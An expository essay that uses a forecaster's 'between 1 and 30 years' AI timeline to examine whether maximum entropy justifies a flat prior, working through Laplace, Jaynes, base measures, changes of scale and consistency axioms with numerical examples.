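# Does the maximum-entropy property of the uniform distribution justify flat priors in AI forecasting?

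## The question and the ideas it rests on

The uniform distribution on an interval gives equal probability to stretches of equal length. Among all distributions on that interval, it also has the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. This theorem alone does not justify spreading belief evenly in a forecast, though doing so may be right. Suppose someone asks a forecaster how many years will pass before AI can do a particular thing, and the forecaster answers, "Somewhere between 1 and 30 years, and I have no idea where." The forecaster then spreads belief evenly over the interval and cites maximum entropy as the reason, arguing that anyone who chose another shape would be claiming knowledge they lack.

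### What the forecaster is claiming

The event in the example is a capability threshold, a defined level of AI performance that people want to forecast the arrival of. Definitions vary. Two of the forecasts summarised in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concern "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* refers to AI systems able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. In *Forecasting Thread: AI Timelines* (2020), where users of the forum LessWrong posted their own dates for human-level AI, one deep-learning researcher counted only systems that make no "silly" mistakes and thought them impossible on classical computers, but added that a laxer definition would bring the forecast roughly into line with another participant's. In the example, the definition is fixed. The unknown is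 the waiting time, the number of years until AI crosses the threshold, and the forecaster claims to know only that it lies between 1 and 30.

A prior is the probability distribution a forecaster holds before taking some body of evidence into account. A distribution that already reflects last year's evidence can serve as the prior for this year's.

A waiting time can take any value in a range, so a forecaster cannot sensibly attach a positive probability to each exact moment. The distribution takes the form of a density instead: a curve over the time axis, where the area under any stretch is the probability that the threshold arrives in that stretch. For a flat prior the curve is a horizontal line. From 1 to 30 is 29 years, so the line must have a height of 1/29, or about 3.4% per year, for the total area to come to one. The forecaster who has "no idea" has thereby accepted some definite numbers:

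- The chance of arrival by year 10 is 9/29, or 31%.
- The median wait is 15.5 years.
- The odds against arrival in the first ten years are a little better than two to one.

The distribution also has bounded support, meaning it gives zero probability to everything outside a finite interval. On this forecast, a wait of six months or 31 years is impossible. Someone who says "between 1 and 30 years" in conversation probably doesn't mean to rule out either one.

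### From indifference to maximum entropy

People gave equal probability to cases they could not tell apart long before the concept of entropy existed. Jacob Bernoulli relied on this practice in 1713. In 1814 Laplace made it the basis of the whole theory of chance, in which one reduces a problem to equally possible cases and then divides the number of favourable cases by the total. *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Shackel and Rowbottom, 2019) quotes a translation of Laplace that describes equally possible cases as "such as we may be equally undecided about in regard to their existence". Johannes von Kries later named this the principle of insufficient reason. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes renamed it the principle of indifference and stated it more carefully, saying that when a person knows of nothing that favours one alternative over the others, all of them are equally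 probable "relative to such knowledge".

Because Keynes states the principle in terms of knowledge, the equal probabilities describe a person's information rather than the coin or the die. Two people with different information can therefore both apply the principle correctly and get different probabilities. A person who has a reason to favour one alternative cannot apply it.

The principle's problems with continuous quantities were known well before Keynes. In 1888 Joseph Bertrand posed a problem about a chord drawn at random in a circle. In its now-standard form, the problem is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. Three reasonable ways of applying indifference give 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. Forecasters face a version of this problem, because spreading probability evenly over the years until an event doesn't spread it evenly over doublings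 of the wait.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed a more general rule in 1957, and it depends on Shannon's entropy. For a finite list of outcomes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the unit is the nat. One can read −ln p as the surprise at seeing an outcome of probability p, small for likely outcomes and large for unlikely ones, and then entropy is the surprise a person should expect on average. The logarithm is there so that the entropies of independent quantities add, as *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (2025) notes. A pair of fair dice has 36 equally likely results and an entropy of ln 36, exactly twice the ln 6 of a single die.

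A fair die has an entropy of ln 6, or 1.792 nats. A die loaded to land on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time has an entropy of 1.498 nats. The six contributes 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.347, and the other five faces together contribute 5 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 1.151. This is the same uncertainty as a fair choice among about four and a half outcomes. A die that always lands on six has an entropy of zero.

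Under Jaynes's maximum-entropy principle, a reasoner should adopt the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what the reasoner knows. Jaynes described the result as "maximally non-committal with regard to missing information". If the reasoner knows only that the die has six faces, the principle assigns 1/6 to each, as Laplace would have done. The two approaches differ when the reasoner knows more. Suppose a reliable source reports that the die averages 4.5 over many throws, where a fair die would average 3.5. The faces can no longer be treated alike, so the principle of indifference gives no answer. Many distributions have an average of 4.5, including that of the loaded die above, and the maximum-entropy principle selects one of them.

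| Die | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 3.5 | 1.792 |
| Loaded towards six | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 4.5 | 1.498 |
| Highest entropy with average 4.5 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 4.5 | 1.614 |

In this sense maximum entropy generalises the principle of indifference. It gives the same distribution wherever indifference applies, and it also covers some cases that indifference does not.

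Shackel and Rowbottom reconstruct the argument for maximising entropy from a few platitudes about uncertainty. There is no uncertainty if only one outcome is possible, and uncertainty is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely. Adding an impossible outcome to the list doesn't change it, while adding an outcome with some chance of happening increases it. Shannon's formula for entropy satisfies the mathematical versions of these requirements, so a person who wants to avoid unwarranted certainty has some reason to make its value as large as the evidence permits. But the platitude about equally likely outcomes is very close to the principle of indifference, so for a bare list of outcomes, citing entropy in favour of equal probabilities adds little to what Laplace had already assumed.

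The forecaster's reasoning is the same as for a fair die. Dividing the interval from 1 to 30 into 29 one-year slots gives the equivalent of a 29-sided die. Entropy reaches its maximum of ln 29, or 3.37 nats, only when every slot has the same probability.

### Flat priors on AI dates in practice

Documented cases of forecasters who reason this way and then adopt the result are rare. The clearest example of a flat distribution over AI dates is used to score forecasts, and nobody has to believe it. Metaculus, a platform where people submit probability forecasts, grades them with a scoring rule, a formula that assigns a score once the outcome is known. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, one of its scores compares each forecast with a "chance" baseline, which for a question about a number or a date is the uniform distribution over the question's range. A flat forecast therefore scores zero.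 As of November 2023, the average score on such questions, across all topics, was +13, so forecasters on the whole did better than flat. Metaculus also adds a thin uniform layer to every submitted density to protect people from extreme scoring penalties when they put almost nothing on the true answer.

The argument from entropy appears most explicitly in a fictional dialogue, Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across the board, will arrive. A character named Humbali points out that someone who expects AGI before 2050 puts more probability on each year than someone who expects it later, and so has a distribution with lower entropy. Humbali concludes that any doubt the first person feels should move the forecast towards maximum entropy, and so towards later dates. Yudkowsky's own character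 replies that the same reasoning would favour a forecast with a median of 50,000 years, which has even higher entropy but implies something like 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years. Humbali has to admit that this would be overconfident.

Humbali doesn't hold a flat prior either. Humbali recommends a distribution over the next century with a median about 30 years out, whereas a flat one would have its median at 50 years. Yudkowsky wrote the character after meeting someone who was puzzled that Yudkowsky's dates had not moved towards those of the funder Open Philanthropy, but being puzzled by this doesn't imply that the person held a uniform distribution.

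Some real forecasts come closer. One participant in the 2020 LessWrong thread divided the future into buckets: 20% for the next 15 years, 55% for 2035 to 2070, 10% for 2070 to 2100, and 15% for later or never. The written answer gives no shape within the buckets. If one reads each as even, the forecast puts about 1.3 percentage points on each year up to 2035, 1.6 on each year from then to 2070, and 0.3 on each year after that until 2100. That is nearly flat for half a century, but the participant got there from a story about bottlenecks and new insights and didn't appeal to ignorance. The statistician I. J. Good did something looser in 1970, projecting an intelligent machine for 1993, give or take ten years. This names an interval and leaves its shape open. (The interval ended in 2003 without the machine.)

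Most forecasters who think about the shape of their distribution choose something other than the uniform. When someone on a forum asked *What's a good probability distribution family* to use for AGI timelines, the answers included the log-normal, gamma, Erlang and log-logistic distributions, which typically rise to a peak and then fall off in a long tail, and nobody suggested the uniform. Some forecasts use a bounded distribution that isn't flat. The economic model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) limits households' beliefs about the arrival date to 60 years to make the computation feasible, but the distribution within that limit comes from a model of successive technical breakthroughs. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a prominent forecast, does use a flat prior, but it applies to the chance that each trial succeeds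 and not to the date.

Flat priors on AI dates may still be common in private. A rough spreadsheet that uses "uniform, 1 to 30" leaves no public record, and the people who use one may never defend it. Even so, the position deserves attention mainly because the argument for it is so natural, and much less because published forecasts depend on it.

### Where the disagreement lies

The forecaster's appeal to maximum entropy combines three questions that need separate answers. One is whether the theorem is true, and it is. On a finite interval with a fixed scale, the uniform distribution has higher entropy than any other.

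The theorem ranks distributions by entropy. Concluding that a forecaster should adopt the top-ranked one also requires Jaynes's principle, which is a claim about rational conduct that a person can reject without making a mathematical mistake.

The argument requires that 1 and 30 years be real limits, that years be the right scale, and that the forecaster know nothing else that bears on the date. The last condition is hard to meet for anyone who has read about AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra with a median of 2052 for transformative AI and a 15% chance by 2036, and a 2023 forecast by Tom Davidson with a median of 2043. These forecasts look like reasons to favour some years over others. The forecaster might reply that they are weak reasons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, gives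 that reply some support by noting that neither Cotra's nor Davidson's model has had systematic independent replication. Forethought argues that lasting disagreement among experts supports a broad distribution over dates. But a broad distribution need not be flat, and a forecaster who distrusts a particular model may still know something that bears on the date.

People who accept the theorem can therefore still disagree about the prior, and five positions cover most of the ground:

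- A flat prior assumes the least, because once the limits are fixed any other shape adds information that the forecaster does not have.
- A flat prior is the safest forecast, because under a logarithmic scoring rule it secures the best score that a forecaster can guarantee whatever the date turns out to be.
- A forecaster who doesn't know whether the wait is a matter of years or of decades should use a log-uniform prior, which gives each doubling of the wait the same probability.
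- The prior belongs on the process that produces the date, such as the growth of computing power or the yearly chance of a breakthrough, and the distribution over dates should follow from that.
- Ignorance does not single out any one distribution, so an honest forecaster should report a set of them or admit that the choice among them is a judgement.

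## What the uniform distribution theorem proves and what it assumes

The theorem behind the forecaster's argument comes in two versions. For n possible outcomes, the maximum entropy is ln n, and only the distribution that gives every outcome probability 1/n reaches it. For a quantity that must lie between a and b, the maximum is ln(b − a), and only the flat density reaches it. Shannon stated the second version in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, for a bounded region in any number of dimensions. StatProofBook, an online collection of statistical proofs, has both.

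### The proof

The shortest route goes through relative entropy, which compares two distributions over the same outcomes. For distributions p and q it is

D(p, q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + … + pₙ ln(pₙ/qₙ).

Relative entropy is also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If outcomes follow p but someone expects them to follow q, relative entropy is how much more surprised that person will be, on average, than someone who expects p.

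The relative entropy D(p, q) is never negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = qᵢ/pᵢ and multiplying by pᵢ gives pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ qᵢ − pᵢ. Summed over all outcomes, the left side is −D(p, q) and the right side is zero, because the p's and the q's each sum to one. Therefore D(p, q) ≥ 0, with equality only if the two distributions agree on every outcome.

To get the theorem, let q be the uniform distribution, with every qᵢ equal to 1/n. Then each term of D is pᵢ ln pᵢ + pᵢ ln n, and the sum is ln n − H(p). Rearranged, this gives

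H(p) = ln n − D(p, uniform).

Since D is never negative, H can never exceed ln n, and it equals ln n only when p is itself uniform.

The last equation is more informative than the theorem because it holds for every distribution. The die that lands on six half the time has 0.294 nats less entropy than a fair die, and that shortfall is exactly its relative entropy from the fair die. In general, a distribution's entropy is a fixed number minus its relative entropy from the uniform distribution. *From Physics to Statistics* (Strimmer, 2026) describes ordinary entropy in this way, as the spread of probability relative to the uniform distribution and a special case of a quantity that allows any reference distribution. On this reading, the theorem is nearly the tautology that the distribution nearest to the uniform one is the uniform one.

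The proof for an interval is the same with integrals in place of sums. For a density f over the waiting time t, the differential entropy is

h(f) = −∫ f(t) ln f(t) dt,

and comparing f with the flat density 1/(b − a) gives h(f) = ln(b − a) − D(f, flat). Between 1 and 30 years the maximum is ln 29, or 3.37 nats.

The theorem requires a finite interval. The uniform distribution's entropy, ln(b − a), grows without limit as b increases, so a forecaster who says only "at least a year" has no maximum-entropy distribution to adopt.

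### Why the continuous formula is a different quantity

The 29 one-year slots between year 1 and year 30 gave an entropy of ln 29, but the forecast doesn't require one-year slots. With months, there are 348 slots and the flat prior has an entropy of 5.85 nats. With days, there are about 10,600 slots and the entropy is 9.27 nats. The entropy grows without limit as the slots shrink, even though the forecaster's knowledge hasn't changed.

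For narrow slots of width Δ, the discrete entropy of a smooth density is approximately h(f) − ln Δ. The term −ln Δ goes to infinity as Δ goes to zero. Differential entropy, h(f), leaves that term out, so *Extropy* (2011) presents it as the limit of a shifted version of the discrete measure. With one-year slots, ln Δ is zero, so the 29-sided die and the continuous formula give the same 3.37. Shannon had simply replaced the sum in the discrete formula with an integral. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, objects that the integral "is not the result of any derivation" and is the wrong measure of information for a continuous quantity.

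One sign of this is that differential entropy can be negative. If the forecaster measures the wait in centuries, the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.30, its length is 0.29, and the flat prior's entropy is −1.24 nats. The entropy of a die roll can't fall below zero, which means certainty, so a negative value can't be an amount of uncertainty in the same sense.

On a grid of equal slots, discarding the infinite part preserves the ranking by entropy because every distribution loses the same amount. But someone has to decide which slots are equal. Dividing the same interval into equal years gives a different limit from dividing it into equal doublings (1 to 2 years, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on). *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) traces the whole difficulty to the result's dependence on which intervals "we have arbitrarily decided to call equal".

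### Linear and curved changes of scale

Renaming the outcomes on a list has no effect on its entropy. A die with letters on its faces is as uncertain as one with numbers, and MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes list this among the basic properties of the discrete measure. Differential entropy does change when someone describes the same quantity with a different variable. The rule is

new entropy = old entropy + average of ln(stretch),

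where the stretch is the number of new units in one old unit, at each point of the scale, and the average is taken over the distribution in question.

Converting years to months stretches the scale by a factor of 12 everywhere. This adds ln 12, or 2.48 nats, to the entropy of every distribution, so the one that ranked highest still does. Converting years to centuries subtracts 4.61 nats from all of them. Using calendar dates instead of years from now leaves entropy unchanged, because the stretch factor is one. A forecaster can freely make linear changes of scale like these.

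A nonlinear change of variable stretches some parts of the interval more than others. If the wait is measured on a logarithmic scale, the year from 1 to 2 occupies 0.69 units and the year from 29 to 30 occupies 0.034, about a twentieth as much. The stretch at a wait of t years is 1/t, so switching to this scale lowers a distribution's entropy by the average of ln t. Entropy falls more for distributions with most of their probability on late dates than for those concentrated on early dates, so the switch can change how distributions rank by entropy.

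Shannon knew this, and wrote that in the continuous case "the measurement is relative to the coordinate system", with equal steps on the chosen scale given equal weight. This mattered little for a theory of communication, because the quantities Shannon cared about, such as the capacity of a channel, depend on the difference between two entropies of the same signal, for instance before and after a noisy message about it arrives. A change of scale alters both entropies by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. A forecaster choosing a prior instead compares rival distributions for one quantity, and a nonlinear change of scale alters their entropies by different amounts.

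### Three flat priors on the same 29 years

In a numerical example, three forecasters accept the same 1-to-30-year bounds on the threshold, claim to know nothing else, and maximise entropy. They differ only in the variable they use.

The first forecaster works in years and gets the flat prior already described. The second works in the logarithm of years and gets the log-uniform prior. The third works in speed, assuming that a fixed distance separates current systems from the threshold but not knowing how fast progress is covering it. If that distance is one unit, a wait of t years corresponds to a speed of 1/t units per year, so waits of 1 to 30 years correspond to speeds from 1 down to 1/30. The third forecaster spreads belief evenly over that range of speeds.

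| | Flat in years | Flat in log years | Flat in 1/years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density at a wait of t years | 1/29 | 1/(3.40 t) | 1.03/t² |
| Chance of arrival within 5 years | 13.8% | 47.3% | 82.8% |
| Median wait | 15.5 years | 5.5 years | 1.9 years |
| Entropy measured in years (nats) | **3.37** | 2.92 | 1.73 |
| Entropy measured in log years (nats) | 0.85 | **1.22** | 0.85 |
| Entropy measured in 1/years (nats) | −1.67 | −0.48 | **−0.03** |

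The chance of arrival within five years is 4/29 for the first forecaster, ln 5 divided by ln 30 for the second, and 24/29 for the third, which is six times the first. The third forecaster's median is so early because half of the range of speeds between 1/30 and 1 lies above 0.52 units per year, and any speed above that finishes the journey in less than two years.

Each prior has the highest entropy on its own scale, as the theorem guarantees, and loses on the other two. Measured in years, the flat prior beats the log-uniform one by 3.37 to 2.92. To move both to the logarithmic scale, subtract the average of ln t, which is 2.52 for the flat prior and 1.70 for the log-uniform. The scores become 0.85 and 1.22, and the log-uniform prior is now ahead. Measured by speed, the original order of all three is exactly reversed. (The tie at 0.85 is no accident. On a logarithmic scale the first and third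 priors are mirror images of each other, one piled up at the late end and the other at the early end.)

Each of the three forecasters can therefore use the same theorem to accuse the other two of "claiming knowledge they lack." The second can say that the first has tacitly assumed the wait is probably long, since more than two-thirds of the flat prior's probability lies beyond ten years. The first can reply that the second has tacitly assumed it is probably short. Neither has made a mathematical error, and entropy can't settle the dispute because they would first have to agree on the scale for measuring entropy.

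The alternative scales are also natural ones. People talk about waits in years, but they also talk about whether something is years or decades away, which is a logarithmic scale. Someone extrapolating a trend towards a target would naturally use speed. A flat prior over speed is probably a poor forecast for most thresholds because it so strongly favours the first two years, but the theorem gives no reason to reject it.

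### Jaynes's correction and the base measure

Jaynes thought the disagreement came from using the wrong formula, and went back to the discrete case to find the right one. Start with n points scattered over the interval, and let them become more numerous, but don't require them to be evenly spaced. Instead, let m(t) describe how densely they are packed around each wait t. Neighbouring points near t are then about 1/(n m(t)) apart, and a density p(t) gives each of them a probability of about p(t)/(n m(t)). Put these probabilities into Shannon's discrete formula and the entropy comes to

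ln n − ∫ p(t) ln[p(t)/m(t)] dt.

The first term grows without limit as the points multiply, so Jaynes drops it, a step that *Eclectic Notes on Uncertainty, Information, and Classical Dynamics* (2024) also sets out. What remains is the corrected entropy

H_c = −∫ p(t) ln[p(t)/m(t)] dt.

The function m is the base measure, the weighting of possibilities against which we measure the entropy of a continuous quantity. A change of scale alters p and m by the same factor at every point, so their ratio and H_c stay the same. The correction removes the dependence on both units and the choice of variable. Strimmer also notes that entropy relative to a reference distribution, unlike ordinary differential entropy, keeps its value under any reversible change of variable.

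Now suppose, as Jaynes does, that the forecaster knows only the bounds. The earlier proof carries over almost unchanged. Let M be the total of m between the bounds, so that m/M is a proper probability density. Then

H_c = ln M − D(p, m/M),

which is largest when the relative entropy is zero, and that happens only when p equals m/M. In full, this is Jaynes's equation 46:

p(t) = m(t) / ∫ m(t) dt, with the integral running from the lower bound to the upper one.

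The maximum-entropy prior is the base measure m, rescaled to total one. If m gives equal weight to intervals of equal length in years, the prior is flat. If m is proportional to 1/t, the prior is log-uniform, and if m is proportional to 1/t², the prior is flat in speed. The three rows of entropies in the table use the same formula with these three choices of m. A forecaster can compute any of these entropies without converting years to another scale.

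The theorem therefore returns the weighting that somebody put in. This is easy to miss in the original version because the base measure is constant. A forecaster who applies the theorem to years has already decided to give the year from 1 to 2 the same weight as the year from 29 to 30, and the flat prior contains nothing beyond that decision. There may be good reasons for equal weighting, but they would have to come from something known about the threshold or from a principle for choosing scales.

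Boltzmann's derivation of entropy, which Strimmer retells, gives a more physical picture of m. If a large number of balls are dropped into a row of boxes, even arrangements can come about in far more ways than lopsided ones. The logarithm of the number of ways, divided by the number of balls, approaches Shannon's entropy. This count assumes that each ball is equally likely to land in any box. If some boxes are wider and catch more balls, one should use the probability of each arrangement instead of the number of ways to reach it, and its logarithm leads to the entropy with a base measure. In the most likely arrangement, each box then holds a share of the balls proportional to its width. Boltzmann had both results by 1878. For the threshold, the boxes are stretches of time, and the three forecasters disagree about whether the box for year 1 to 2 is as wide as the box for year 29 to 30.

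### When the forecaster knows more than the bounds

Maximum entropy has a larger effect on the answer when the forecaster has further information. If the forecaster also knows the average of some quantity, Jaynes's general solution is the base measure multiplied by an exponential factor chosen to produce that average.

Suppose a source that the forecaster trusts completely puts the expected wait at 8.5 years. This is already the average of the log-uniform prior, so with a base measure of 1/t no tilt is needed, and the chance of arrival within five years stays at 47%. With a constant base measure, the prior is flat and its average is 15.5 years, so the maximum-entropy solution tilts it into a density that falls by about 11% with each additional year. This raises the chance of arrival within five years from 14% to 39%. The gap between the two forecasts narrows from 33 percentage points to 8.

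Judging the method by the bare interval alone is somewhat unfair, because the base measure usually matters less the more a forecaster knows. It matters most when the forecaster knows only that an event will happen in 1 to 30 years, because nothing else then determines the shape of the distribution within that range.

### Whether the discrete version escapes

A forecaster who uses the list of 29 slots to avoid choosing a scale still relies on a base measure, which counts each slot once. *Entropy under disintegrations* (2021) notes that discrete entropy depends on a reference measure, "contrary to what is usually stated", and that relabelling leaves it unchanged only because people count items equally before and after. Equal counting is hard to dispute for a die, because its faces are six separate things linked by a physical symmetry, but the slots on a time axis exist because somebody chose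 where to divide it.

In *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) show that this equal counting requires a separate assumption. They study which methods of inference give the same answer when a problem is restated in an equivalent form. In their example, the only information about a building concerns the number of people on each floor, and the task is to estimate how many are in each room. A method needs a fixed rule, called the base measure, for dividing a floor's total among its rooms. Their consistency requirements imply that there must be such a rule but don't determine what it is. The rule becomes an equal division only if one also requires that swapping the labels on the rooms makes no difference. Trésor and colleagues say that this extra requirement is "exactly the principle of insufficient reason", and they complain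 that the literature often conflates the method that includes it with the one that doesn't.

Their result confirms by a different route that maximum entropy, applied to a bare set of possibilities, assumes indifference. For the threshold, the interval from 1 to 30 is not already divided into possibilities, so someone has to choose how to divide it. Requiring the prior to stay the same under every relabelling would not help, because relabellings on a continuous scale include nonlinear stretches, and no density keeps its form under all of them. Jaynes accepted this, writing that we "obviously cannot have" invariance of form under every change of parameter.

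After equation 46, Jaynes wrote that m is, up to a constant factor, the prior for "complete ignorance", and that the remaining ambiguity is "just the ancient one which has always plagued Bayesian statistics". He did not present the equation as a vindication of flat priors. Bertrand's chord problem had exposed the same difficulty eighty years earlier. Jaynes still considered complete ignorance an indispensable concept, and compared those who reject it to someone who rejects Euclidean geometry because physical points do not exist. He proposed to fix m by asking which changes to a problem leave the forecaster's state of knowledge the same. For an unknown time scale, this method does not give equal weight to equal numbers of years.

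## The view that a flat prior assumes the least

A forecaster can defend weighting years equally as the most modest choice, even though the theorem gives no reason to do so. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, the 1957 paper that introduced the maximum-entropy principle, Jaynes called the highest-entropy distribution "the least biased estimate possible on the given information". Williamson (2024), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, restates the reason: adopting this distribution commits a person least on the questions that the evidence leaves open. In *The Principle of Maximum Entropy*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant said that the principle still works for a person who knows nothing about how a quantity is distributed, "by giving you the flat prior".

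### What an uneven forecast would claim

A rival forecaster who also knows only the bounds might put 12.5% on each of the first four one-year bins and 2% on each of the remaining 25. Half of the rival's probability would fall within five years. This distribution has an entropy of 3.00 nats, against 3.37 for the flat one. The rival considers arrival between years 2 and 3 more than six times as likely as arrival between years 20 and 21.

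A forecaster with a flat prior can ask a rival why they put more weight on early years. If the rival has a reason, such as a trend in computing power, then the rival knows more than the bounds and should share that information so both can use it. If the rival has no reason, the extra weight implies knowledge the rival lacks. The same challenge applies to forecasts that favour late dates or peak in the middle.

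Jaynes also wanted priors to be objective, meaning that two people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. Many uneven distributions fit the bounds of 1 and 30 years, and forecasters who chose among them by taste would have no way to settle their disagreements. If they all give every bin the same probability, they all get the same prior.

The maximum-entropy principle also lets people move away from a flat distribution once they have evidence. Jaynes gives the example of an impurity atom that can occupy any of many sites in a crystal. The chance that a neutron bounces off the atom depends on the site, and it averages 0.50 if all sites are equally likely. When X-ray experiments show that the atom moderately prefers certain sites, the maximum-entropy estimate of that average falls only to 0.48. A very strong preference would bring it down to 0.09. The method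 departs from uniformity only as far as the evidence requires, as one would want a cautious reasoner to do.

### Shannon's axioms for uncertainty

All of this treats entropy as the right measure of how much a forecaster claims to know. Shannon supported that reading by listing three requirements for a measure of uncertainty:

- A small change in the probabilities makes only a small change in the measure.
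- When all outcomes are equally likely, a longer list of them is more uncertain.
- If a person learns the outcome in two stages, the total uncertainty is that of the first stage plus the average uncertainty left for the second.

Shannon proved that only the entropy formula, up to the choice of unit, meets all three requirements. The flat prior on 29 bins illustrates the last requirement. A forecaster might first learn whether the threshold arrives within five years. The chance that it does is 4/29, so the uncertainty about the answer is 0.40 nats. The remaining uncertainty about the exact year is ln 4 if it does and ln 25 if it doesn't, or 2.97 nats on average. The two stages add up to 3.37 nats, which is ln 29, the entropy of the flat prior.

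These axioms determine how to measure the uncertainty in a distribution that someone already holds. Choosing a distribution also requires Jaynes's principle, which isn't among the axioms and Shannon didn't need. Shannon offered the axioms mainly to make his definition of entropy plausible, and thought its real justification lay in its implications.

### Shore and Johnson's consistency axioms

The engineers John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried to supply what Shannon's axioms leave out. As *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) puts the difference, Shannon's axioms characterise entropy as a measure of information, while those of Shore and Johnson characterise the consistency of an inference that maximises it. Jaynes had written in 1968 that no formula other than Shannon's seemed able to do the job, and that someone could probably prove this rigorously. Shore and Johnson published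 their proof in 1980. For a finite list of outcomes, they required the following of a method of inference:

- The information leads to one answer and not several.
- The order in which someone lists the outcomes makes no difference.
- A person who has separate information about separate groups of outcomes can deal with each group on its own or with all of them at once, and gets the same result.
- The same holds for separate information about two different systems, such as two dice.

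These conditions are appealing because they only forbid a method from giving two answers to one problem. Shore and Johnson concluded that any method that meets them by maximising some quantity must give the same answers as maximising Shannon's entropy. Other researchers reached similar results. In *Common sense and maximum entropy*, Paris (1998) went further, arguing that a single common-sense principle is enough to characterise maximum entropy within a "rather narrow context".

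Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, reviewed these proofs and found them either flawed or dependent on unreasonably strong assumptions. The reasonable part of the conditions, Uffink showed, also permits a whole family of measures called Rényi entropies. They have the form

ln(p₁^q + p₂^q + … + pₙ^q) / (1 − q),

where q is a positive number that somebody has to choose, and Shannon's entropy is the limiting case as q approaches 1. *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018) restates Uffink's theorem and agrees that the axioms as they stand allow more than Shannon's formula.

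The choice of q can change the resulting probabilities. For the die with a reported average of 4.5, switching from Shannon's entropy to q = 2 lowers the probability of a six from 0.347 to 0.310 and that of a one from 0.054 to 0.024. Someone who accepts only the weaker conditions has no reason to prefer Shannon's answers.

*Learn your entropy from informative data* (2023) traces the gap in the proof to a hidden assumption in how Shore and Johnson used the condition on separate systems. Suppose a forecaster has a reliable average wait for each of two thresholds, but no information about how the two are connected. Shore and Johnson's reading requires the forecaster to treat them as independent, so the early arrival of one would not change the forecast for the other. But having no information about a connection is different from knowing that there is none, and two AI thresholds quite possibly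 depend on the same chips and research. Jaynes would have defended the assumption by arguing that a reasoner with no information about correlations shouldn't assume any. Others think the assumption limits where the method applies. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) advises people who study strongly correlated systems to replace Shannon's form of entropy with a wider family.

But this dispute hardly matters for the flat prior. If the reasoner has only a list of outcomes, every Rényi entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely, just as Shannon's is. Uffink's critique weakens the case for using maximum entropy with known averages more than the case for a flat prior over the forecaster's 29 bins.

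A more serious difficulty for that forecaster is that Shore and Johnson started, as *Learn your entropy from informative data* points out, with a more general method. It takes an existing prior and changes it as little as possible, as measured by relative entropy, to fit new information. They then introduced maximum entropy as the case where the existing prior is uniform. Without new information, the general method leaves the existing prior unchanged, just as maximum entropy returns the base measure. The axioms therefore give a reason to revise a flat prior in a particular way, but little reason to hold it in the first place.

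### Counting sequences

Jaynes had another argument, which depends on counting and not on axioms. Suppose someone repeats an experiment M times, and result 1 comes up m₁ times, result 2 comes up m₂ times, and so on. The number of different sequences with those totals is

W = M! / (m₁! m₂! … mₙ!).

As with Boltzmann's balls and boxes, frequencies with higher entropy can come about in more ways when M is large.

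The effect appears even in very small cases. Oikonomou and Grünwald (2015), in *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints*, count 243 ways of putting five balls into three bins. The most even splits, 2–2–1 and 3–1–1 in any order, account for 150 of them. With 29 bins and a thousand repetitions, frequencies close to flat can come about in roughly 10¹⁶⁰ times as many ways as the rival's pattern, which has half the results in the first four bins.

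By the concentration theorem, if the reasoner also knows an average, nearly all the sequences that fit it have frequencies close to the maximum-entropy distribution. Earlier proofs held only in the limit of infinitely many repetitions and assumed that the known averages were exact. Oikonomou and Grünwald calculate how many repetitions are enough, allowing for some error in the averages, and regard concentration as powerful support for the maximum-entropy principle.

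But a capability threshold is crossed only once. With M = 1 there are 29 possible sequences, each consisting of a single result. In each sequence, one bin has a frequency of one and the others have zero, so W always equals 1 and there is no concentration. The forecaster could say that the 29 sequences deserve equal probability because each counts once, but this is the principle of indifference again, and the counting adds no support for it.

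Repetition wouldn't remove the assumption either. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's notebook *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006) explains the theorem in terms of probability. If a very large sample from a uniform source happens to have the right averages, its frequencies will almost certainly be close to the maximum-entropy ones. A source that isn't uniform leads to a different distribution, so counting every sequence once assumes a uniform source. Shalizi concludes that maximum entropy works as a shortcut for calculating probabilities in special circumstances but isn't a general logic of inference.

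Jaynes held that the counting shows which frequencies are overwhelmingly likely only if the reasoner's information includes every constraint that operates in the experiment. He thought a failure caused by a missing constraint could be the most useful outcome of all. Around 1900, the physicist J. Willard Gibbs's maximum-entropy methods gave wrong predictions for the heat capacities of materials because they left out a constraint nobody had known about, that energy comes in discrete levels. Physicists could discover this because they could repeat their measurements. An AI forecaster would have only one arrival date, which is compatible with almost any prior, and could learn very little from it about what the flat distribution had left out.

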